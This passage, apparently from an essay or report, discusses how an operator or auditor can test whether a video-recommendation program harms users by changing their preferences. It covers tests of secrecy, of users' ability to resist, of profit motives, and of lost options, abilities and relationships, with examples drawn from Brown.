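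The operator can test whether the program's influence depends on secrecy by telling a random half of new subscribers what the program promotes and how it is likely to change their habits. If patience with long films then falls by 0.4 points among those who were told and by 1.6 among those who were not, three-quarters of the effect depended on people not knowing. If both groups change equally, the influence did not depend on secrecy, though people might still have been unable to resist it.

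To test resistance, the operator can ask new subscribers which changes they want to avoid, give a random half a control that should prevent those changes, and see whether it helps. Binding limits on phone use are one such control. An ordinary off switch may not be enough, since in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, the political attitudes of people who turned off X's algorithm did not shift back significantly.

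Profit is the easiest of the three to measure, because the operator can calculate δ for income instead of ratings. But profit alone doesn't show harm, since a language school also earns more from students who have come to love the language. Profit does show that the operator had a motive to change people, or at least no motive to stop, so an auditor can use it to decide where to look first.

Hidden and profitable influence can still do people good. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". Neither service explained its recommendations, and both earn money by keeping people's attention. Brown still counts this as a gain in self-understanding, because House used the recommendations to raise questions she answered for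 herself rather than simply accepting them as a verdict.

Brown's invented example of Farah shows why openness still matters. Farah considers herself a progressive Muslim, but her feed is full of content for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative and pulls away from her relatives. The recommender may have chosen the content only because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. She would have avoided the mistake if the system had explained why it showed her this content.

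### What people can no longer do

Outcome tests look for losses that do not depend on how satisfied anyone is. The most useful are losses of options, abilities and relationships, which most of the candidate standards would count as bad, other things being equal. Each needs a comparison with the waiting list, because people who don't use the video service also forget their Spanish and lose touch with friends.

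| Loss | What the operator could measure | A harmless change that could look like a loss | A harmful change the measure could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Whether users can still find and choose what they used to watch | The catalogue drops films that nobody wants | Everything is still there, but users no longer think of looking |
| Abilities | Scores on a language test, or on questions about a long documentary | Users swap Spanish for the piano | Users can still concentrate but never want to |
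| Relationships | Time with friends and family, as recorded by both sides | A new parent sees less of old friends | Time together is the same, but everyone is watching clips |

Paying subscribers to watch a long film can help show whether they have lost the ability to follow one or only the taste for it. The operator pays subscribers and people on the waiting list to watch a 90-minute documentary and answer questions about it. If subscribers do as well as the waiting list, they can still follow a long film but prefer not to. If they do worse even when correct answers earn more money, the service has probably reduced an ability they could use elsewhere, such as at work or when reading to a child. That loss is easier to call a harm than a change in what they enjoy.

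These measures involve value judgements, since somebody decides that a language test matters and a video-game score does not. The operator can make the choice less arbitrary by fixing the list of measures before launch and asking future users what they would be sorry to lose. The case for harm does not depend on any one theory of welfare if the losses appear on that list, the program caused them, and people either did not know it was happening or could not prevent it. A subscriber who knew what the program would do and could have avoided it, but gave up Spanish anyway, has probably made a choice, even if others regret it.

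Even if a change in preferences harmed people, reversing it may not be the right response. They may have built their lives around the new preference, and by their current weights, returning to the old evenings would lower their score from 7.4 to 5.4. They might have been better off had they never changed, but a sudden reversal could hurt them again. The operator could immediately stop the program from changing new subscribers, show existing subscribers their old answers, and let them decide whether they want help going back.
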